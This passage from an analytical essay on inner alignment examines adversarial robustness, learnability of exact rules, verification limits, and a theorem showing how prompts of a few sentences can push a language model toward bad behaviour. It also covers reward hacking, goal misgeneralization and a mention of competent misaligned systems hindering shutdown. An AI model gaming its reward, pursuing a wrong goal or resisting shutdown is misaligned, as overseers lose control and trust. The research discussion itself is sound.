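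The same researchers nevertheless found that networks became easier to fool as resolution rose. For one adversarially trained network, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of seed images fell from 0.00067 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.00002 at 400 × 400. The total distance is about 3 at both resolutions, although the vectors representing the larger images are about six times as long. This fits the Gaussian calculation, although the data don't meet its assumptions. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the data's geometry or the way neural networks are built.

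A more direct test is to measure how close trained networks come to the limit that concentration imposes. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched real datasets for the best place to put a classifier's errors. They looked for a set of images that holds a given share of the data and grows as little as possible when expanded to include every image within a small pixel change of it. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, they found a set that held 14.2% of images and expanded to 29.2%. The leading robust network at the time had an error rate of 12.7% on unaltered images and 53.0% under attack. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3, the gap was much smaller, with 8.3% for the expanded set and 10.7% for a robust network under attack.

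Networks have since improved. Another set that Mahloujifar's group found on CIFAR-10 held 5.9% of images and expanded to 18.1%, while the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 had error rates of 6.3% on clean images and 26.3% under attack. Part of the gap remains, and the true limit may be even lower, since a better search might find a set that expands less. So concentration can't account for all the failures of current networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that the expansion of sets on a sphere probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The networks' own structure may contribute. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that untrained networks with random weights have adversarial examples too.

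### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

If geometry allows more robust networks, they may need to be larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower limit on their size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. The paper measures smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest amount by which a function's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the constant is L, an attacker who needs to move the output by 1 must move the input by at least 1/L, so a small L protects every input.

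Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters. The law has three main assumptions. The inputs must follow a concentrated distribution, or a mixture of several. The labels must contain some noise that the inputs don't determine, and the network must fit the training labels more closely than this noise would allow without memorizing. The parameters must also be of limited size. Then, with high probability, every network in the family that fits the data has

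L ≥ roughly √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the noise. The proof considers one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. On concentrated inputs its outputs cluster around a single value, so the chance that it matches n random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

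Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas fitting the labels without this constraint takes only about n. For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, nd is about 47 million. A network with only 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant at least on the order of √784, or 28. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for suitable data. They construct a function with a smooth bump at each training input, as high as the correct label. This function memorizes the training set but would be useless on new digits.

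Bubeck and Sellke suspect that 47 million parameters is too high for MNIST, because real digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law would require one to ten million. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, a similar estimate is 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the largest networks robustly trained on it at the time had about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. The law concerns smoothness and training error, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under attack.

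The factor of d depends on the concentration assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and obtains a bound of about √(n/p) for any bounded data. A network with about n parameters could satisfy this bound. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves that the original bound still holds for data with heavier tails than Gaussian data, as long as the network isn't too large relative to the number of examples. For larger networks, the guaranteed bound is weaker, and for some such data a much stronger one would be false.

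Other recent work extends the law to more networks and losses. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on parameter size for a common kind of two-layer network, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The limit is necessary for three-layer networks, since Bubeck and Sellke built one with huge parameters that violates the law. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law to common classification losses. In *The Price of Robustness*, Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) proved a version for classifiers that output only a label and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. Their version replaces smoothness with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes, and keeping that distance large again takes about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10,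 the distance grew with network width.

### Christiano's conjecture

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has conjectured that with enough capacity and data, adversarial training would probably produce a network that correctly classifies every slightly altered natural image. He also conjectured that the smallest such network is larger than the smallest one that correctly classifies most of these images. He offered this as the most reasonable guess at the time.

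The law of robustness supports the first half, at least for networks that fit noisy labels. It doesn't establish the second, because it shows that a smooth fit needs at least a certain number of parameters, not that this number is enough. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random features models, a simple type of model, which stay sensitive to small changes in their input however many parameters they have. Computation could also be an obstacle. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems for which a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but no algorithm in a broad class can find it efficiently.

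The experiments are more encouraging. On the concentric spheres, more training data eliminated a network's hidden errors. The scaling formula from Bartoldson's group also suggests that networks could approach human performance on CIFAR-10, though only with an enormous amount of compute. If the conjecture is right, the networks in the previous experiments failed on altered photographs because they had too little data or compute, and those failures give little support to the idea that every learned system must fail somewhere.

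Even then, the conjecture covers only small changes to natural images, and most possible inputs are nowhere near a natural image.

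## What a finite system can get right on infinitely many inputs

A system can be right about inputs that look nothing like its training examples. A short addition program correctly adds numbers that nobody has ever written down. People who argue that no learned system could match its training objective this completely often conflate three claims: that no finite system agrees with its training objective on every input, that engineers can't rely on training to find one that does, even if it exists, and that nobody could verify that a system does. Premise 2, that every finite learned system fails on some input, follows only from the first claim, because an unreliable training process sometimes succeeds and a system that nobody can check may still be right.

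### Finite systems that never fail

To add two binary numbers, a program needs one digit of memory and a rule for a single column. Starting from the right, it adds the two digits in each column to the carry from the column before. It writes 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd, then carries 1 if the total is 2 or more and 0 otherwise. If the carry into a column is right, the written digit and the next carry are right too. The first carry is 0, so every digit is right, however long the numbers are.

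Training can find this rule. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, feeding it one column at a time. It then added 62,500 pairs of larger numbers without an error. The network was small enough for the researchers to read, and they proved that it computes the column rule and so correctly adds any two whole numbers. No value in the network exceeds 3, so a real computer's limited precision doesn't undermine the proof. Other networks in the paper keep a count that can grow forever, which a real computer would eventually fail to store.

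A system that declines every request is simpler still. If the training objective penalizes harmful answers and treats a refusal as neutral, this system doesn't fail on any input. An objective that also rewards useful answers would count many of its refusals as failures. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more useful system. It combines any model that always finishes its computation with a second program that checks each output. If an output fails the check, the system replaces it with a fixed output that passes, so the final output passes on every input. The hard part, as the paper acknowledges, is writing a check that captures what people want.

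Neither the adder nor the refuser compares options by a learned standard, as a learned optimizer does. A small value-learning agent comes closer. Put it in a row of three rooms with an exit on the right of room 3. The agent receives a reward of 1 for leaving, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. For every room and direction, it keeps an estimate that starts at zero. After each move it replaces the estimate with the reward it received, plus 0.9 times the best estimate for the room it has reached. Once it has tried every move often enough, the estimates stop changing:

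| | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 (wall on the left) | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| Room 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Room 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

These are exactly the values that the training objective assigns, so the agent ranks every move in every room correctly and always goes right. As with KataGo, programmers wrote the comparison and training supplied only the numbers. The example is also easy because the agent has seen all three possible inputs.

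Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim, and the network that separated two spheres without error was already evidence against it. It could still be true of harder tasks, because there are more ways to assign yes or no to infinitely many inputs than there are finite programs, so no program computes most of these rules. Engineers rarely train on such a rule, though. A computer usually has to score outputs by the training objective, so the objective is itself a finite program, and a large enough system could contain a copy of it. When people score the outputs by judgement, there may be no such program, and whether a finite system could be right on every input remains an open question.

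### Whether training finds the right rule

Hubinger doubts that training will find the right objective, because finite data fit many others too. Training would find it if it tended to produce simple objectives and the right objective were the simplest one that fits the data. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely when so many objectives are possible. An objective that is simple for the engineers may also be complicated for the system. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans pursue food and avoid pain, which are much easier to define in terms of sensory input.

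A preference for simplicity can still lead to the right objective if the data keep growing. Suppose each possible objective is written as a string of bits, and training always picks the shortest string that fits the data. If the right objective takes k bits, fewer than 2^(k+1) objectives are as short or shorter. Any of these that isn't just another way of writing the right objective disagrees with it on some input, and one such input in the data eliminates it. A finite number of well-chosen examples is therefore enough for training to pick the right objective, though possibly written another way. A preference for fast programs gives no such guarantee, because the fastest program that fits the data may be a table of the training answers that gives arbitrary outputs on other inputs. Hubinger broadly accepts that penalizing length helps, though not in every case.

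How much data this takes depends on how rarely the rivals disagree. A rival that disagrees on a share q of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − q)^n. To have a 99% chance of eliminating every rival that disagrees at least that often, engineers need about

n = (0.7·k + 5) / q

examples. For an objective of 1,000 bits and a q of one in a million, that is about 700 million. Rivals that disagree more rarely may survive, and those that disagree only on inputs the data source never produces always survive. Random data can therefore make a system nearly right on average long before they make it right everywhere. Adversarial training tries to shorten the process by looking for the informative inputs directly.

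Experiments on arithmetic have produced this kind of rival. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) describes trained networks that correctly added more than 99% of random pairs of numbers much longer than those they had trained on, but failed when a carry had to pass through many digits in a row. In random binary numbers, a carry runs for k places with probability 2^−k, so the chance of a 30-place run is about one in a billion. The trained network usually handled runs of 20 but not of 30. The researchers also trained a decimal version from 1,121 random starting points. In 94% of cases, the network was wrong more often than right once carries reached seven to nine digits, while in 5.5% this did not happen before 33 digits. Several rules fit the training data, and the random starting point influenced which one the network learned.

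Researchers can test every input when a problem is small enough. *NCPU* (2026) reports training 13 networks to add four-bit numbers. Eleven were right on all 256 pairs, and the other two failed on one pair each. Two networks for eight-bit numbers failed on 7 and 6 of the 65,536 pairs. These networks produce their answers by repeatedly updating a grid, and training had covered at most 128 updates. When the researchers ran four networks longer, three lost most of their answers by update 256.

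Lan and colleagues obtained their perfect adder by changing the training objective. They scored each network by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to describe the data with its help. A search procedure made random changes to a large population of networks and kept those with lower scores. Even 100 training pairs were enough to produce a network that passed every test, whereas the best conventionally trained network reached 79.4%.

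Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether training would at least keep a perfect network by further training networks that already solved tasks such as matching brackets. With the usual penalties on large parameters, or with no penalty, training moved the networks away from the perfect solution. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, explain why for the simple task of recognizing a run of a's followed by equally many b's. The exactly correct network is not an optimum of the usual training objectives, but it is an optimum when training minimizes description length.

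Minimizing description length did not always lead to the right rule either. On a task with two kinds of brackets, Abudy and colleagues began with a correct network of 579 bits and ended with a slightly wrong one of 327 bits. The smaller network needed only about 9 more bits to describe the training data, so its total was lower. This is a small example of Hubinger's worry. But a poor fit adds more bits as the amount of data grows, while the size of the network stays the same. If the extra bits grew in proportion to the data, the correct network would have the lower total with about 29 times as much data.

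In the 2021 experiments on the same task, with 20,000 training examples, a correct hand-built network did score better than the one that training found, so the search had missed a better solution. Gradient descent, the method used to train almost all large networks, can't minimize this kind of description length because the length changes in jumps.

Other methods also learn exact rules under favourable conditions. The networks in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) trained on numbers of at most five digits and made no errors on the long examples researchers tried, up to the limit of their hardware. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that networks can learn binary addition from very few examples, but the proof is for infinitely wide networks that accept inputs of one fixed size. Addition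 is also a favourable case because a very short rule covers every input, whereas nobody knows how many bits it would take to write down an objective such as being helpful.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

A system that is right on every input would be of limited comfort if nobody could tell it from one that is nearly right. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

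The proof uses Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program P and input w, whether P ever stops when it runs on w. Suppose that a perfect safety checker existed, and that a program with no output counts as safe. Build a new program Q that first runs P on w, discards the result, and then does something unsafe. If P never stops, Q never gets as far as the unsafe part, so it is safe. If P stops, Q is unsafe. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops, which no algorithm can do in general. (If silence counts as unsafe, the same construction works with a safe action at the end.)

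Melo and colleagues apply this to inner alignment and conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about individual programs, such as the one for the adder. It also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes gives no verdict. Engineers could then discard every design for which the checker gives no verdict. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building systems only from parts and operations with proofs that carry over to the whole.

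The theorem also doesn't apply to programs that always stop and accept inputs of limited size, because in principle someone could try every input. Most neural networks meet both conditions each time they produce an output. Trying every input is infeasible in practice, since there are about 10^7398 possible pictures of even 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Faster methods exist, but Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists results showing that verification can be extremely slow in the worst case, even for simple properties of common networks. Großmann believes general guarantees are unattainable, but notes that these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

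Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues' finite machines are not enough, because a general AI might keep rewriting itself and a guarantee would have to cover whatever finite machine it became next. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure, even though a statement can be checked in any one of them. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change.

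Gumbau Mezquita concedes that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment. Like Rice's theorem, the result about self-modification concerns all such systems at once, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee for a particular one. A system that adopted a change only with a checked proof that the property survives would keep its guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita counts such a rule as a sacrifice of generality, since the system must give up good changes that it can't prove safe. How much it would lose by doing so is unknown.

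*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a stronger conclusion from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, namely that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But the theorems concern every program such a system could run, while a guarantee needs to cover only the programs it does run. For example, a computer that can run every program might only ever run the adder.

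### Unprovable statements about prompts

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts from a different theorem, Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Vassilev considers a chatbot with a policy that blocks some prompts. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt makes a longer prompt that the policy should also block. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The theorem is that, for every checker, some true statement related to the blocked prompts has no such proof.

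The statement is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a large number of bits. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. A program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some x, and then output that x. The program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus some fixed code, so for large n it is far shorter than n bits. If it found a proof, it would output x and so contradict the statement it had just proved. Therefore, for large n, no such proof exists for any x.

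The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, not about whether the policy blocks x, and the proof takes x from the set of prompts that the policy does block. If a policy blocks every prompt, the set of blocked prompts is infinite and the theorem holds, but no prompt gets through. A policy that blocks exactly those prompts containing a certain word is just as easy to check on any prompt, although almost nothing is provable about the shortest programs that output those prompts.

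Vassilev extends the theorem to chatbots that accept prompts of limited length. In one case of the proof, short programs can output all the blocked prompts, so the statement about x is false. Vassilev counts this case as a success because the checker doesn't accept the statement. But the theorem requires a *true* statement without a proof, and a checker that rejects a false one is working properly.

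### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that safe and highly capable AI is impossible, beginning with the claim that the project contradicts itself. Engineers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules they want a system to follow. Yao claims that teaching a rule takes comprehensive examples, and that only someone who already had the full list of rules could supply them. The perfect adder is a counterexample to the claim that comprehensive examples are needed, since it learned all other sums from 400. Whether a rule such as "avoid harm" can also be learned from partial examples is an open question, and Yao's argument doesn't settle it.

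The formal arguments rest on the assumptions that a capable system can represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that safety means no catastrophic output on any input. The geometric argument is that safe networks, as points in the space of possible parameters, have measure zero. They take up no volume, as a line takes up no area, so a random choice would almost surely miss them. In the proof, each network has a safety margin and counts as safe if that margin is at least ε. The proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change to a safe network's parameters will push its margin below ε.

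That step contradicts the proof's claim that the margin varies continuously. If a network's margin is above ε, continuity means that it stays above ε under all sufficiently small changes to the network, so the network lies in a region of safe networks with positive volume. For example, suppose a system with one input x between 0 and 1 acts unsafely only when w·x + b is positive. Every choice of w between −1 and 1 and b between −3 and −2 is safe, and these choices fill an area of 2. Two of Yao's later results, on what training paths can reach and what can be learned from finite data, assume that safe systems have zero volume or are even rarer, so those results are also unsupported.

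Another argument is that safe functions are too rare to find. With m input bits there are 2^(2^m) possible yes-or-no functions, so if only one is safe, the safe share is tiny. But correct functions are also rare in addition. There are 2^256 ways to assign a single output digit to the 256 pairs of four-bit numbers, and only one is correct, yet 11 of the 13 networks described in *NCPU* got every digit right. Training can find such rare functions because it doesn't choose uniformly at random. Yao also argues that real safety rules contain more information than any network can store, but gives no estimate of either amount. In any case, a system that declines whenever it is unsure needs only part of the rules.

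Yao's complexity argument is the most solid. For any logical formula with m variables, one can build a system that acts safely exactly when its input makes the formula true. The system is safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true. Checking whether a formula is always true is *coNP-complete*. One counterexample is enough to refute it, but nobody knows a method that confirms it quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Verifying safety on every input is therefore just as hard in the worst case.

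Yao defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable system will seek out the rare situations in which it fails. That is a reason to cover the worst *input*, but the theorem is about the worst *system*, meaning the design that takes longest to check. Engineers have some choice over designs, though they may still end up with one that is hard to check, since ordinary training doesn't favour systems that are easy to verify.

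The theorem also applies only when the tolerated share of failures is below 2^−m, a threshold that shrinks as m grows. One in a billion is below that threshold only when m is less than 30, and a computer can try all the inputs of a system that small. At this tolerance, sufficiently complex systems therefore fall outside the theorem's hard region, although Yao suggests that they fall inside it.

### How a prompt can shift a language model

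A theorem about language models comes closer to supporting premise 2, because it concludes that failing inputs exist and describes how to construct them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text. The framework treats this distribution as a mixture of two others:

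P(text) = a · P_bad(text) + (1 − a) · P_good(text)

P_bad describes a writer who behaves badly, P_good one who behaves well, and a is the weight on the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. Training a model to behave well makes a small. The model continues a prompt in proportion to the probabilities of whole texts, so the prompt acts as evidence about which component is writing. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s,

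odds of bad to good = a/(1 − a) · P_bad(s)/P_good(s).

Suppose a is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is e (about 2.7) times as probable under the bad component as under the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad component by e.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of bad to good | Weight on the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 7 | 0.0011 | 0.11% |
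| 10 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20 | 485 | 99.8% |

The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so about 14 sentences give even odds. Making *a* much smaller helps little, since even at one in a trillion, 28 sentences are enough.

The theorem replaces the factor of e with an average. Let B be a score for behaviour that runs from −1 to 1, and suppose that the bad component's expected score is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. Suppose too that in text written by the bad component, each new sentence adds on average more than β to the logarithm of the odds. Then for any ε above zero, some prompt of about

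(1/β) · (ln(1/a) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. With β = 1, a of one in a million and ε = 0.1, that is 18 sentences. The proof finds the prompt by sampling text from the bad component itself.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common defences. If the operator puts a text that encourages good behaviour before the prompt, the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user must write more to outweigh them. Generating n answers and showing only the best adds ln(n)/β sentences to the guaranteed length, or about five for 100 answers and β = 1.

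Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a model, so the researchers estimated realistic values using substitutes, such as a version of Llama 2 (a family of models from Meta) that they had trained to behave badly. They estimated ln(1/a) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, which implies even odds after roughly one to six sentences. For one chat model, the fitted values implied three sentences, close to the length at which it actually started behaving badly. They also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the model before training from human feedback. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

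The assumption that the components are separable is stronger than it looks. A model could ignore everything before the current sentence and write a bad sentence with a probability of one in a million each time. No prompt would make bad behaviour more likely, even though its probability isn't zero. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because no component of it persistently writes bad sentences. Such a component could have a weight of at most one in a million to be consistent with one bad sentence, one in a trillion with two in a row, and so on towards zero. Real language models do adapt to earlier text, so the mixture is a reasonable description of them, but how well it fits is an empirical question.

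A limit on prompt length is a weaker obstacle. Every real model has one, and Wolf and colleagues note that a short limit could in theory protect a well-aligned model. With β = 1, however, a limit of 10,000 sentences would keep the odds from reaching even only if a were below about 10^−4343. A small β would help more. If each sentence added only 0.001 to the logarithm of the odds, it would take almost 14,000 sentences to overcome a weight of one in a million.

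The theorem also applies only when a is above zero. Standard language models compute their probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, as Lan and colleagues point out about conventional networks in general. Every possible text therefore has some probability, however well the training went. But this doesn't guarantee a persistent bad component, as the model without memory shows. Engineers can also add parts that the mixture doesn't include, such as a filter that replaces certain outputs. If a system always declines, a is exactly zero.

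Even when all the assumptions hold, the model fails only as measured by the score B, which may differ from its training objective. A model trained only to predict text *should* continue 14 hostile sentences with another hostile one, because that is what usually comes next.

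## Whether a failure on one input shows a different objective

According to Premise 3, if a system fails on an input, its learned objective disagrees with its training objective on that input. But a cleaning robot that spills its dust could be pursuing something other than clean floors, or it could be pursuing clean floors and have misjudged where the bin was. The premise also doesn't define what it means for two objectives to disagree.

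### What agreement could mean

Suppose a robot has four plans for a dusty room. The table gives each plan's score under the training objective and under four possible learned objectives, A to D.

| Plan | Training objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep and empty the bin | 10 | 25 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Sweep and leave the bin full | 6 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
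| Tip the dust out and sweep again | −20 | −35 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

If agreement means equal scores, all four learned objectives disagree with the training objective. But A's scores are twice the training scores plus 5, so a robot with objective A still makes exactly the choices that the training objective favours, even between risky plans.

Objective B ranks the four plans in the right order, but its numbers are spaced differently. Suppose the robot could also take a shortcut that has an even chance of ending with an empty bin or with dust all over the floor. The shortcut averages −5 under the training objective, which is worse than staying on the charger, but 2.5 under Objective B, which is better.

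Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that such reversals are hard to avoid. They call two reward functions *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected score under one while lowering it under the other. If every randomized policy is available, two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction, a second theorem about finite lists of policies. Under a mild condition, every reward function can be paired with another so that the two are unhackable but do not rank the policies identically.

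Objective C agrees with the training objective only about which plan is best. If the lid jams and the robot can't empty the bin, C favours tipping the dust out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same weakness in reward functions that researchers infer from an agent's behaviour. Under the standard assumptions, an inferred reward works well in the environment where the researchers observed the agent, but they can't guarantee that it will work in a new one. The paper also notes that a policy can earn the highest possible expected reward even if it would choose badly in states it never reaches.

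Objective D leads to the wrong plan, since leaving the bin full scores 4 points less than emptying it. But if people require only that the robot never tips the dust out, D is satisfactory, even when the lid jams. A robot with the wrong best plan can therefore be safer than one with the right best plan.

If a robot always carries out the plan that its learned objective ranks highest, then a failure shows that the two objectives disagree about the best plan, and so also about the ranking and the values. Premise 3 is true of such a robot. Success shows much less, because robots with objectives B and C do the right thing in this room.

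### Objectives that score different things

The LessWrong post that rejects robust alignment denies that the two objectives could agree in any of these senses, because the training objective scores only whole systems and the learned objective scores only plans. The post concludes that there is no general way to say whether the two agree, and that robust alignment is at best an odd, extreme case.

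This argument doesn't depend on adversarial examples, since it would apply equally to a system that never fails. It also undermines the argument from adversarial inputs, because a failure can't show that the two objectives differ if nobody can compare them.

One reader replied with the example of two robots, one trying to turn the world into paperclips and the other into staples. Each robot's objective guides a search over that robot's actions, so by the post's reasoning the two objectives would also be incomparable. But they conflict, because both robots act on the same world and push it towards different states. Anyone can compare the objectives by scoring those states.

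Another reader constructed the missing link. Suppose that the score of a whole system is an average of scores for its outputs:

F(s) = the sum over all inputs x of D(x) · u(x, s(x)),

where D(x) is the probability of input x, s(x) is the system's output on it, and u is the score for that output. Suppose also that a function g turns each internal plan a into an output. Then G(a) and u(x, g(a)) are both scores for the same plan on the same input, and one can compare them directly.

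Engineers train classifiers this way, by averaging a loss over examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards for its actions, has a similar structure. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward function scores single steps, and a policy's score is the sum of those rewards, weighted by how often and how soon the policy takes each step. The three-room agent from the previous section shows that a system's estimates can even match the training objective's values exactly.

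F determines only how outputs compare on a given input, not their actual scores. For example, if two inputs are equally likely, adding 5 to every score on one and subtracting 5 from every score on the other leaves F unchanged. If D(x) is zero, the scores on x can be anything. Premise 1 requires agreement on every possible input, so the training objective must also be defined on inputs that training never produces.

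Some objectives also can't be split into separate scores for each input. Suppose engineers want a robot to keep to the same side in two corridors, but either side will do. Left-left and right-right are acceptable, while left-right and right-left are not. If a policy's score is the sum of its scores in each corridor, the two acceptable policies have the same combined score as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that there are tasks no ordinary reward function can express, whether the task is a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of whole sequences of events.

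The replies still refute the claim that the two objectives are incomparable in general, because most training objectives break down into scores for outputs. But the replies rely on the function g, which translates the system's internal representations into what happens outside it. A robot's learned objective might score whether the floor is clean according to the robot's own model, and that model can be wrong.

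### Mistakes and different aims

Now suppose the robot's learned objective is identical to the training objective, but the robot mistakes a heating vent for the opening of the bin. It tips its dust into the vent, expecting a score of 10, and gets −20. The robot has failed on this input even though the two objectives are the same, so Premise 3 is false as stated. It holds only if the system perceives its situation correctly, predicts the results of its plans correctly and searches well enough to find the best plan.

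Vladimir Mikulik developed this distinction with several of the researchers behind the 2019 definitions. His post *2-D Robustness* treats robustness as two quantities: how well a system's capabilities carry over to new conditions, and how well its objective does. A system breaks if its capabilities don't carry over, but if they do and its objective doesn't, it will competently achieve the wrong thing and might even hinder attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better, since people may prefer a system that gets hopelessly confused in a new situation to one that competently pursues the wrong objective. Mikulik concedes that there is no obvious way to measure the two quantities.

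Christiano had already made a similar distinction between *benign* and *malign* failures. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation. In a malign failure, it remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. Benign failures can still do serious damage, because the erratic behaviour may serve an attacker or occur when the stakes are high. But Christiano thinks eliminating them in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, and hopes to rule out only malign ones.

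Hubinger built the distinction into revised definitions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). They use the idea of a *behavioural objective*, which is roughly the objective that a perfect method would infer from unlimited observation of the system:

- A system is *capability robust* if it performs well on its behavioural objective even outside its training conditions.
- It is *objective robust* if the best policy for its behavioural objective is aligned with the training objective.
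- A learned optimizer is *inner aligned* if the best policy for its learned objective is aligned with the training objective.

Hubinger uses the "best policy" to describe how the system would behave if it never made mistakes. Under these definitions, a robot that tips dust into a vent by mistake can still be inner aligned. Hubinger also now uses a weaker sense of "aligned", which requires only that a system not take actions people would judge bad or dangerous. This is closer to acceptability than to having the same values.

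A reviewer of the post found several terms unclear, including what it means to perform "well" or to infer an objective perfectly. The reviewer's example is an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous system. It is hard to say which capability this researcher lacks.

Inferring an objective from behaviour requires an assumption about mistakes. A common one, called Boltzmann rationality, is that an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β · value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose a robot empties the bin 99 times out of 100 and tips the dust out once. Under this assumption, emptying the bin is worth ln(99)/β more to the robot than tipping the dust out, or 4.6 more if β is 1, and the one spill was a mistake. Suppose a strange pattern on the floor then makes the same robot tip the dust out 99 times in 100. From this input alone, we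 would infer that the robot prefers to tip the dust out. The spills count as mistakes only if we also assume that the robot has the same objective here as elsewhere, which contradicts premise 3.

### Evidence of a different aim

A single failure therefore can't show whether a system has a different objective, but other evidence can. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, as requiring both that the agent fail at the intended goal and that it be robustly capable with respect to some other goal under the new conditions.

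The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the right end, then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The paper counted this separately from cases where the agent died or got stuck, which were failures of capability. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

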